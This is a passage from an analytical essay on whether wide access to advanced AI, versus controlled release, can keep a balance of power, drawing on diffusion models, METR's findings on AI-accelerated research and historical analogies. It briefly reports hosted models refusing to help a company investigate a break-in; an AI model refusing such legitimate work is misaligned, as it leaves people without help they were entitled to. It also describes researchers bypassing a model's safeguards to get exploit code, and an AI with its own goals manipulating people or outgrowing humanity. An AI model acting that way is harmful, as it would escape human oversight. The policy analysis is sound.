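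Commey then adds up how long each side has the capability, giving later years less weight. With a discount rate *ρ*, the total is λ/[*ρ*(λ + *ρ*)]. With his *ρ* of 0.35, adversaries get the equivalent of 2.09 years and defenders 1.90, compared with 2.86 for anyone who had the model from the start. The total always rises with λ, so withholding gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when λS exceeds λD.

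Releasing the model helps those who would otherwise still be waiting for the capability. In the baseline, 50% of defenders and 39% of adversaries are still waiting after one year, so defenders gain more from a release then if the model is equally useful to both. Adversaries gain more when defenders would otherwise get the capability faster. With λS at 0.2 for adversaries and λD at 1.5 for defenders, release adds nearly four times as much to adversaries' capability as to defenders'. Adversaries can also gain more if the model is more useful for attack than for defense.

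The model treats the two waits as independent, so it omits an important case in which both end at once. When a company publishes the weights of an equally good model, adversaries and defenders can download it on the same day. If that happened after six months, 38% of adversaries and 30% of defenders would already have a substitute, and the rest would get one together. Withholding would then have given adversaries only a small advantage.

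An organization that can download a model may not be able to run it. Commey notes that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, recommends at least 64 AI chips for running its Kimi K3. A state agency could probably start using it the same day, while a small hospital would have to find someone to host it.

### Casual attackers and copies nobody can recall

Withholding a model can be the better policy even when adversaries are quicker than defenders. One reason is opportunistic misuse by people who would never steal a model but would misuse a free one. Release would give them a capability they have almost no other way to get.

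At the baseline rates, opportunists need to do only a little harm for release to make matters worse. At the one-year mark, release adds 0.50 units of capability for defenders and 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries. If each unit prevents one unit of harm in a defender's hands and causes one in a sophisticated adversary's, the net benefit is 0.11 units. Opportunists gain a whole unit of capability, so release makes matters worse if they do more than 0.11 units of harm with it.

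The other reason is that a company can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to help poisoners, but it can't recall copies of published weights. In the same calculation, an expected harm of more than 0.11 units from copies that stay in circulation would also be enough to reverse the result. A company therefore can't decide what to do just from knowing that λS exceeds λD.

Other features of the model favour release. Independent defenders know different programs, languages and local systems, so together they can protect more than a single central team could with many copies of the same tool. Experts can strip safeguards out of open weights, but the safeguards can still help because a casual attacker may not bother to remove them. In the baseline, Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the open-weight AI's usefulness to defenders by 13%.

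He compared four policies on these assumptions. The best policy gave selected defenders the model 1.72 years before everyone else. Immediate release with safeguards was a close second, permanent control was third, and release with minimal restrictions was last. He then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent control was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% of those with the most.

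These percentages depend on which combinations he tried, so they aren't probabilities. Across all levels of misuse, control was best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and in 32.3% with wide ones. Nobody has measured the quantities that matter most, including how long adversaries wait and how many people would become attackers if a model were free.

### Followers reach where the leader was

Even if nobody published weights, a small group could wait until training its own model became cheap. Training gets cheaper because chips do more calculations per dollar every year and better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

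Falling costs let more people afford a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. The same budget also buys a better model, which is the performance effect. Because the biggest spenders get better models too, they keep discovering new abilities first, while existing abilities spread to others.

The classifier's cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. At that rate, a group with a hundredth of a leading company's budget could match the leader's present model in about three and a half years. By then the leader would have a much better one. If both budgets stayed the same, the group would stay that far behind, but leaders have historically raised their budgets faster than others have.

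When a task has a performance ceiling, followers can catch up because the leader eventually can't improve any further. By the early 2000s, programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, so a bigger budget now improves results very little. Software security may also have a ceiling, if it is possible to find every flaw in a program. But in direct contests such as trading or lawsuits, including those Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyers would fight, a small advantage in performance may bring most of the reward.

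Pilz and colleagues also point out that releasing weights lets others skip the cost of training. This probably explains why open-weight models trail by months, while a small group training its own model would trail by years. Wide access therefore depends on a handful of companies that pay for training and then release the weights. If they stopped releasing them, people would keep the models they had already downloaded but would fall further behind with every new closed release.

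### How much time defenders have

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when an ability first appears at the frontier and when nearly everyone has it. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argued that as training gets cheaper, stopping the spread would require increasingly intrusive controls. She would rather use the buffer to prepare. Her approach accepts that access will eventually be wide, but it relies on a period when access is still narrow.

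The buffer for general ability is the 93-day lag that Raschka measured. Barry and AISI both found a longer lag for computer attacks. AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On simulated attacks through a whole network, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model nearly seven months older. So defenders may have longer to prepare for long automated attacks, though AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

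Open-weight models can be cheap to use once they catch up. At advertised prices, a long network attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

How much good the buffer does depends on how quickly defenders act. Commey gives the chance that a defender finishes deploying protection before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate *μ* and the release comes after *τ* years, the chance is

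[*μ*/(*μ* + λS)] × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + λS)*τ*)).

Suppose an equally good open-weight model ends the buffer after four or seven months, and adversaries' private routes still take 1.05 years on average. The results are:

| Average time to deploy protection | Chance of success with a 4-month buffer | With a 7-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 93% |
| 4.8 months (Commey's baseline) | 50% | 63% |
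| 12 months | 25% | 35% |

Cutting the deployment time from 4.8 months to one helps far more than adding three months to the buffer. This is a reason to spend on automatic updates and on people to install patches, and a government can pay for both without controlling anyone's access to AI. But the slowest organisations would need help long before the average one finished deploying, and a vaccine programme is harder to cut to a month than a software update.

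The buffer also begins before anyone has noticed the new ability. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to require large developers to test their models thoroughly and share what they find. Without such tests, three months of a four-month buffer could pass before defenders learn that the ability exists.

### Copying whatever works

Parties that are behind might still keep their share of influence by copying the leader's methods. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined this hope in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). Suppose an AI system with its own goals controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence, each should do about as well as the AI, and people should end up with about 99% of the influence.

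The assumption is that people can copy an AI's strategies, so that for any strategy the AI could use, a group with similar resources has one that works equally well. If this holds, a group with most of the resources can keep most of the influence without anyone being in charge. This is probably the most precise version of the hope that a majority can protect itself.

Christiano also discussed how it could fail. People may be unable to build AI that serves them, which would leave them with worse tools than their opponent. They also need food, clean air and physical safety while they compete, which an AI may not need. A skilled manipulator could persuade them to give up what they have. An opponent that minds destruction less than they do can threaten to destroy what everyone wants.

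Christiano was writing about AI systems that compete for influence. For misuse by people, the exception about destruction matters most. If a poisoner releases a pathogen, 99 towns gain nothing by learning to release pathogens too. They could use his research methods to develop a vaccine, but that is a different task and may take much longer. Human bodies are also a weak point when the attacker has vaccinated himself or is ready to die. The exception about manipulation covers fraud, since a pensioner can't recover her savings by learning how the swindler took them.

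The difficulty of building obedient AI gives criminals no special advantage, because their systems might disobey them too. It is a serious problem, but the danger comes from AI itself rather than from people misusing it.

Copying works better as a defence when attack and defence use the same skill. A bank that runs a gang's flaw-finding tool on its own software finds many of the flaws the gang would have found. A company whose rival discovers a cheaper way to train models can often adopt it. Copying therefore protects better against domination than against misuse, but followers still need time to copy the leader before its advantage becomes permanent.

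### When a lead grows by itself

Buterin worries that economies of scale may let a party with twice the resources make more than twice the progress. To see how this would affect the balance between two parties, suppose one has size 2 and the other size 1, and each grows at a speed equal to its size raised to some power.

| Speed of growth | Ratio at the start | After 0.5 units of time | After 1 unit | After 1.3 units |
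|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size to the power 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Size | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Size to the power 1.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 38 |

If one party starts twice as large as the other and each grows in proportion to its size, the larger stays twice as large. If growth is instead proportional to size raised to the power 1.5, the smaller party grows from 1 to 4 in one unit of time while the larger grows from 2 to 23.3, making it 5.8 times as large. Neither party has attacked the other and the smaller one's growth has sped up, but it can no longer restrain its rival.

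Under the formula, the larger party grows to infinity after about 1.4 units of time, which can't happen. Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would slow its growth first. A balance is safe from this kind of growth only if such limits take effect before the leader is too far ahead to catch.

Diffusion also limits a leader's advantage. If followers can always copy what the leader had a few months ago, the gap is limited to the leader's growth over those months. But if that growth speeds up, the gap in capability can widen quickly even when the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they could handle, measured by how long the task takes a person. Closed models had been doubling that length every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead meant they could handle tasks 1.74 times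 as long. If the length began doubling twice as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, they could handle tasks about 3 times as long. If it doubled every month, they could handle tasks 21 times as long.

Mozilla's data showed open-weight models gaining on the leaders, with the length of tasks they could complete doubling every 3.9 months. If that pace held and the leaders did not speed up, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months.

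### AI that improves AI

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better, is the most likely way for a smaller system to outgrow larger ones. Zuckerberg has conceded that such a system might become more powerful than everyone else combined. In the essay Meta published, he writes that it might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity by improving its own efficiency. With that gain, a system with 1% of the world's computing power would slightly exceed the rest combined, since 1 × 100 is more than the remaining 99.

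He also thinks that any laboratory that refuses to put substantial computing power into self-improvement will fall behind. He proposes that Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while still devoting "the significant majority" of it to what individual people want. He adds that several laboratories might achieve self-improvement at about the same time and check one another, but he doubts that anyone could count on such systems being benevolent.

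Zuckerberg's remedy limits shares of computing power, but the danger he describes comes from efficiency. If one system becomes 100 times as efficient and its methods stay secret, people can hold 99% of the computers and still have less effective computing power than that system. The plan would work if the improvements quickly reached everyone's personal agents, so it depends on how long that lag is. It also requires laboratories to restrain themselves. A laboratory that put 40% of its computers into self-improvement could overtake one that put in 10%, and Zuckerberg doesn't say who would stop it.

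The best outside evidence on whether this feedback has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

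According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

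Runaway growth requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, so doubling the pace once doesn't qualify. If every developer went twice as fast, followers would stay the same amount of progress behind. METR's figure of 80% suggests that improvements do speed up later ones, but it doesn't show how strong this feedback will become. The pace already affects the buffer, though. If the whole frontier moved at Anthropic's new speed, a lag of 93 days would cover about six months of progress at the old speed.

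METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. This secrecy slows the diffusion that would otherwise limit a leader's advantage. It also makes a balance harder to manage, because rivals and governments can't respond to a lead they don't know about. Even the company may be slow to recognise its own lead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

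### Eighteen days without Fable

People can lose access to advanced AI after they get it, though most models of timing assume they keep it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version for selected defenders with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, an order on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic.

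Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable. Its other models stayed available. Willison (2026) kept sending Fable a greeting to see when it would stop responding, and got his last reply shortly before ten that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

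Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the bypass was minor, but if its tests are right, the order withheld only what an attacker could get elsewhere.

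Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government had meanwhile also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6, which went only to a small group of approved customers.

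The episode complicates the claim that everyone will have powerful AI. By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, and they lost it within five hours because of a single letter. Nobody had to show that they had misused it. A balance that relies on hosted models is therefore distributed only for as long as the host and its government allow. The order was meant to apply only to foreigners, but everyone lost access because the company didn't know who its users were. A controller that wanted to exclude only some people would need to check everyone's identity, so the honest majority would lose some privacy.

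People who favour central control can take some encouragement from the speed of the shutdown, which shows that a government can withdraw a hosted model almost at once. It does not show that a government could do the same with open weights. Axios noted that Chinese companies were meanwhile still releasing open-weight models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic sent Fable's users to.

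Defenders could guard against losing access to hosted models by keeping an open-weight model in reserve. Commey reports that the AI company Hugging Face recommended this after hosted models refused to help it investigate a break-in. The reserve model would be some months behind the best closed model, but the US government could not cut off access to it. Without a reserve, an interruption uses up part of the time in which defenders are supposed to be ahead, because developers of open-weight models keep working while defenders wait. An 18-day interruption would use up about a fifth of a 93-day buffer.

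## The historical record of order without a central authority

A model can show that a balance is possible but not that one has ever lasted, because modellers choose their own numbers. History has real cases of people and states without a central authority. States have never had a world government above them, medieval Icelanders managed for three centuries without a king or a police force, and many small bands of hunters have lived without anyone who could give orders. Historians can't rerun these cases with a ruler added, so it is often hard to tell how much the lack of one mattered.

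### States with no ruler above them

According to balance-of-power theory, when one state threatens to dominate the rest, the others build up their armies or ally against it, so no state ends up in control. Scholars developed the theory from European history since about 1500, which it fits fairly well. Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler all provoked coalitions that stopped them.

In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) tested balance-of-power theory on systems that had not been used to develop it. They and six other scholars wrote eight case studies, ranging from Assyria in 900 BC to East Asia in 1900 and including ancient India, the rise of Rome and the Americas. They classed a system as hierarchical once a single state dominated most of it. They also checked whether weaker states had tried to resist, in case the theory was right about how states behave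 but wrong about the results.

In case after case, one state came to dominate the others, and the project counted all eight cases against the theory. A few counterexamples are enough to refute a universal law, but these can't show how often balances last, because the editors chose cases from outside modern Europe rather than a random sample. The degree of domination also varied. Persia ruled most of the Middle East but failed to conquer Greece, and Korea governed itself for centuries while acknowledging China as its superior.

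Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why resistance to a rising power fails. Stopping it protects every other state, including those that did nothing, so distant states free ride and leave the work to the rising power's neighbours. Some neighbours join the rising power for a share of the spoils. States are also unsure which state is the real danger, and opposing one may help another.

Conquest must also strengthen the conqueror. A ruler who can tax and conscript the people he conquers grows stronger with each victory, much as captured land supports more fighters in Hirshleifer's model. Newcomers can also restore a balance of power. Russia and the United States joined the European contest from outside and helped defeat states that might otherwise have won it. Chinese developers of open-weight models have played a similar part in AI, and this check would be much weaker if newcomers could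 no longer afford to enter.

### How Qin conquered its rivals

The most detailed example of these failures comes from China. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui (2004) compared early modern Europe with the Chinese states between 656 and 221 BC. For the first three centuries, the Chinese states behaved as balance-of-power theory predicts. Five of them (Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei) tried to dominate the others, and each either faced an opposing alliance or overreached. An observer in 357 BC would have had good reason to call the balance stable.

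The next year Qin, a rather weak state on the western edge, began a series of reforms. It replaced nobles with officials chosen for ability, gave land to every registered man and taxed almost everything he grew beyond what he needed to live. It also conscripted soldiers and rewarded them for victories with land and honours. Before the reforms Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and it won 47 of those 51.

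Only eight of the 51 wars met with an allied response. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the three that defeated Qin did too little damage to stop it. The six other leading states also attacked one another, in 27 of the 95 wars. Qi looked more dangerous than Qin until about 288 BC, and an alliance crushed Qi four years later. By the time Qin was clearly the main threat, the states that might have stopped it were badly weakened.

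Qin was good at dividing its enemies. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about a third of a mile) if he would abandon his alliance with Qi. He did, but Qin gave him only six. In 247 BC an alliance under a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the other states never formed an effective alliance again.

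Qin's neighbours had to guess one another's strength, unlike the companies in Acemoglu's coalition model, and AI laboratories may have to do the same. Qin also offered Chu a good deal to keep it out of a coalition, and a laboratory could do this to a rival by offering it chips or models on good terms.

A leader that doesn't seize territory may meet even less resistance. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) examined five centuries of alliances and found that European states often allied against the strongest land power but much less often against the leading sea power. Fewer and smaller coalitions formed against a state as its share of naval strength grew, and many states preferred to ally with it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want their neighbours' land. A company that sells access to the best AI is more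 like a sea power than a land power in this respect, so its customers may see little reason to oppose it until they depend on it.

In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, the political scientist Daniel Nexon concluded from his review of four books on the subject that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the theory. He thought the evidence may be consistent with a weak version, in which states face pressure to balance but a balance isn't guaranteed.

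Even a successful balance of power can harm its weaker members. Europe's great powers kept one another in check in the eighteenth century, but they fought many wars. Between 1772 and 1795, three of them divided Poland, partly so that none would gain more than the others. Each state dealt with ordinary crime through its own courts and soldiers, so this history is useful evidence about domination but has little bearing on misuse by private people.

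### Nuclear deterrence among nine states

Zuckerberg's critics and supporters both point to nuclear weapons, which a few rivals have held for decades without using them on one another. Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist who developed the best-known modern version of balance-of-power theory, argued in 1981 that the slow spread of these weapons would make war less likely. A leader planning an ordinary war can persuade himself that he will win with few losses, but if his enemy has nuclear weapons, he has to accept that a few of them might survive his attack and destroy his cities. A country with a small arsenal can therefore deter one with a much larger arsenal.

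Waltz set three requirements for nuclear deterrence: some of the weapons must be able to survive a first strike, their owner must not need to fire them quickly in response to a possible false alarm, and nobody must be able to fire them by accident or without authorization. He thought that even poor and unstable states would meet these requirements, because their survival depended on it.

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in their 1995 book, doubted that military organisations are so sensible. He argued that officers tend to favour striking first, follow routines that leave weapons exposed, and have reasons to hide their mistakes. One of several examples he had found in American records comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm for sabotage. The wrong alarm went off at an airfield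 in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway.

Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. Some of them have fought each other directly, as the Soviet Union and China did in 1969 and India and Pakistan in 1999, but they kept the fighting limited. This record is impressive, but it is too short to settle the argument between Waltz and Sagan. More than one state has had the bomb for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one for all 77 years would have been only 2%, so the risk was probably lower. But at 1% a year the chance of avoiding one would have been 46%, and that risk would still make a nuclear war more likely than not within a century.

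Nuclear weapons have also never been widely distributed. Roughly 180 states have none, partly because of a treaty, international inspections, export controls and heavy pressure from the states that have them. Every nuclear state also guards its weapons closely, so a citizen of Pakistan has no more access to them than a citizen of Peru. Waltz himself wanted the weapons to spread gradually, and only to states.

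Small anonymous groups would not meet the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. A country hit by a missile knows where it came from, and so whom to strike back at. But after letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI took nearly seven years to name the man it held responsible, and by then he had killed himself. Weapons that can survive a first strike don't deter a group that has no cities to lose. A million strangers also can't install hotlines and study one another's habits for decades, as the nine nuclear-armed governments can.

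### Private law in medieval Iceland

Iceland from about 930 to 1262 comes closer to what Wroe's critics would need, since the people without a ruler were individuals. The Icelanders had a yearly assembly, written and remembered laws, and courts, but nobody to enforce the courts' decisions. Friedman's *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979) describes how they treated every offence, including killing, as a matter between the offender and the victim or the victim's family, who had to bring the case themselves.

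If the plaintiffs won, the court usually ordered the offender to pay them a fine. If he refused, the court could declare him an outlaw, which meant that anyone could legally kill him and that sheltering him was illegal. If an outlaw resisted with the help of his friends, every injury they inflicted gave somebody a new case against them, so in principle he made more enemies the longer he held out.

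The weakness of this system is that a poor man can't collect a fine from a strong one. The Icelanders solved this by letting the victim give or sell his claim to someone else. A farmer with no armed friends could hand his case to a powerful neighbour, who would prosecute it and keep some or all of the fine. This made even a weak victim worth defending, and a would-be robber had to consider who might take over the claim.

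The law also encouraged killers to identify themselves. A man who killed openly and announced it soon afterwards at a nearby house could normally settle with a fine. If he hid the body or concealed the killing, it was murder, and the court could outlaw him even if he offered to pay. Medieval Icelanders evidently understood that private enforcement depends on identifying the offender. An intruder on a computer network can hide much more easily than a farmer could on an island where people knew one another. The intruder may also own nothing that a court could seize, which would make a claim against him hard to sell.

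Friedman judged the system a success. He estimated that even in its last and most violent half-century, Icelanders killed one another at about the US murder rate when he was writing, between 9 and 10 per 100,000 people a year. That rate is high, but it does not indicate chaos. The estimate depends on sagas, though, and saga writers probably recorded the deaths of chieftains' followers more carefully than those of servants.

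The market in chieftaincies brought the system down. Several dozen chieftains appointed the judges and represented farmers in disputes, and a farmer who disliked his chieftain could choose another. But a chieftaincy was private property, which its owner could sell, lend or leave to his son. From the late twelfth century a few families collected them, and by the 1220s or 1230s about half a dozen families held nearly all of them. In large parts of the country, farmers no longer had another chieftain to choose.

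Feuds between neighbours grew into regional wars, and in 1238 about 3,000 men fought at Örlygsstaðir, a very large number for Iceland's small population. The king of Norway recruited rival chieftains into his service, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted him as their ruler.

Friedman suggested the concentration of wealth and power as one possible cause, and the attraction of foreign monarchy as another. Church taxes probably contributed too, because from 1097 chieftains who owned churches kept part of the tithe, an income that didn't depend on keeping their followers happy. The sale of claims may have had a similar effect, because chieftains often took land in return for their help. This drift towards a few strong protectors is close to what Nozick predicted, although it took more than two centuries.

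Modern anarchists often present Iceland as proof that people can do without a state. Gogłoza, in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, accepts that Icelanders made, judged and enforced their laws privately but criticises the anarchists' interpretation. Early Icelanders kept slaves, and the protection a poor man got from the law often depended on his chieftain. Iceland was also unusually safe from invasion, and even a favourable account from the Mises Institute notes that it needed no army for this reason. Icelanders still kept violence within limits for three centuries, though their weapons could kill only one person at a time.

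### Small societies that restrain bullies

The chieftains won partly because ordinary farmers didn't unite against them in time. People in much smaller communities often manage to unite. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed reports on 48 societies, from bands of hunters to settled tribes, to see what people did when someone tried to order the others about.

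When a man tried to dominate a group, its members usually began with gossip and ridicule. If that failed, they ignored his orders, deposed him or moved away from him, and in extreme cases they killed him. Some groups act before there is a problem. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, people insult the meat that a successful hunter brings home so that he won't begin to think of himself as a chief.

Boehm thought that these people, like most, wanted to dominate others but cared even more about not being dominated, so they joined together to keep down anyone who tried. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. It is probably the best historical example of a majority restraining a dangerous minority with no one in charge.

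The survey has important limits. Boehm relied on what earlier anthropologists happened to record, and they had not all looked for the same things. He couldn't say how often such restraint fails, because the societies weren't a random sample. Some of the societies also lived under colonial governments that might have intervened if the violence had escalated.

Size is a larger problem for applying the result to billions of people. Boehm contrasted small communities with powerful chiefdoms, kingdoms and early states, where people no longer restrain their leaders in this way. In a camp of thirty, everyone knows who the bully is, hears about his behaviour the same evening and can see who is failing to help, so free riding is difficult. A dozen AI laboratories whose researchers know one another might be able to restrain a reckless colleague in a similar way, but strangers on the internet would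 find it much harder. Someone quietly growing a pathogen is also harder to notice than a bully who has to boast and threaten in public.

In later work Boehm argued that hunting weapons helped make this equality possible, because a weak man with a spear or a poisoned arrow could kill a strong one who was asleep. At least for groups of a few dozen, this supports the forum commenter's claim that ordinary people are safe only while they can threaten the powerful.

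### Firearms

Countries don't show the same pattern. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated in 2017 that civilians in Yemen had about 53 guns for every 100 people, while those in Japan had fewer than one. Japan is a stable democracy, and Yemen has spent years in civil war under rulers few people chose. Weapons in private hands therefore aren't enough to make people free. But two countries are too few to prove that guns make people less free, and poverty and war explain much of the difference. Guns also strengthened rulers, because a government that could tax its people could buy more guns and train soldiers to use them together.

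Wroe used the example of guns to argue against giving everyone superintelligence, and people who favour wide access often use it to argue the opposite. Many US states have passed right-to-carry laws, which let almost any adult without a serious criminal record carry a hidden handgun in public. Because the states did so in different years, researchers have been able to study misuse by comparing crime in states that had changed their law with crime in states that had not.

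In 1997, John Lott and David Mustard used data from American counties for 1977 to 1992 and found that murders fell by about 8% after a state adopted a right-to-carry law. Rapes and serious assaults fell too. Lott, who expanded the work into the book *More Guns, Less Crime*, attributed the result to deterrence. He argued that a robber can't see who has a hidden gun, so each person who carries one also protects people who don't. If he was right, this would be a case of the honest majority protecting itself through numbers.

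Other researchers soon found that the result depended on which years and statistical method they used. One difficulty was that crack cocaine drove up violence around 1990, especially in the cities of states that had not adopted the laws, which made the states with the laws look better regardless of the laws' effect. In 2004 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, decided that the evidence didn't support a conclusion in either direction.

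In 2019, John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber re-examined the effect of right-to-carry laws on crime, using data up to 2014. For each of 33 states that had adopted such a law, they combined several states without one into a "synthetic" state whose earlier crime rates closely matched it. Ten years after adoption, violent crime was 13 to 15% higher in the real states than in the synthetic ones. At that rate, a state that would otherwise have had 400 violent crimes per 100,000 people would have about 456. They estimated that an average state would have to roughly double its prison population to cancel out the increase.

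Later work by Donohue and others on large cities suggests how this happens. After right-to-carry laws passed, thieves stole more guns, and the police solved a smaller share of violent crimes. Widely distributed AI might have similar effects if criminals used stolen or freely downloaded models and the police became less able to solve crimes.

The research organisation RAND regularly reviews studies of concealed-carry laws and has grown more confident that these laws increase violence. *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) rated the evidence that they increase violent crime as only "limited" and found the results on homicide inconclusive. *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) rated the evidence that they increase firearm violence as "supportive", RAND's highest rating. The latest edition of RAND's *The Science of Gun Policy* came out in July 2024. We Are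 The Mighty, a military news site, reports that the supportive rating covers total homicides, firearm homicides and overall violent crime.

A review from the conservative Manhattan Institute argues that 25 years of studies have not resolved the question, because researchers get different answers from much the same data. The Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public* adds that earlier studies mostly grouped laws that require a permit with laws that don't, which limits what they can show about carrying without a permit. On balance, the better recent studies count against Lott. But they concern who may carry a gun in public in a country where guns were already common, so they can't show what would happen if a whole population went from having no guns to having many.

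Guns are a poor guide to AI because they differ in ways that make widely held AI look more dangerous. The owner of a capable AI can use it to get a better one, as Herd pointed out, while a handgun bought in 1990 is no more powerful today. A gunman also has to stand near his victims, which limits how many he can kill and gives witnesses a chance to see him. Someone attacking through a network or with a pathogen can be on another continent.

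A gun protects its owner only by frightening or shooting an attacker, whereas an AI that finds and repairs software flaws can make an attack fail without threatening anyone. The American studies are therefore much stronger evidence against relying on armed citizens for deterrence than against Buterin's plan for better defences.

All of these studies also took place in states with police, courts and prisons. An armed citizen who stops a robber calls the police and expects them to arrest the robber rather than him. Even Lott's favourable results came from adding armed citizens to a working state. They would therefore support Howard's proposal to keep the police and drop the gatekeeper, but not a world with neither police nor a gatekeeper.

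## Experiments in which people or AI agents police one another

In a laboratory, an experimenter can run the same game with and without fines, or with and without a police force, and compare what the players do. Outside the laboratory, nobody can withdraw the police from half of the American states to see how armed citizens manage without them. Since 2024, computer scientists have run similar games with AI agents in place of people.

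### Paying to punish

In a public goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a shared project. The experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among the players, regardless of how much each gave. In a common version, four players get 20 tokens each, and each token put into the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player. If they all give everything, each ends up with 32. If one keeps his 20 while the others give theirs, he gets 44 and they get 24. Companies that depend on the same free software face a similar choice when somebody has to pay for fixing it.

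Peer punishment adds a second step, in which everyone sees what each player gave and can pay one token to take three from somebody else. The free rider gained 12 tokens by keeping his 20, so the others can cancel his gain by spending a total of four tokens. But a player who will never meet the free rider again gets nothing back for punishing him. If people were purely selfish, nobody would punish, and free riders would keep their gains.

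In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied punishment among 240 students, none of whom met the same person twice. About 84% paid to punish somebody at least once in six rounds. In the last round with punishment, 78% gave at least 15 of their 20 tokens to a group project, while 59% gave nothing in the last round without it. Because the players were strangers and nobody was in charge, this is about as close as a laboratory comes to the situation Altman hopes for, in which the good majority stops the occasional bad actor.

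Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought that life without a ruler would be a war of all against all, wrote that covenants without the sword are "but words". Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested that remark in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). Groups of eight invested in a shared pool that paid less per token the more heavily they used it, as a fishing ground does. These are the results from the version with larger budgets:

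| What the group could do | Share of the best possible return | After the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Fine one another without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Talk once and choose to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

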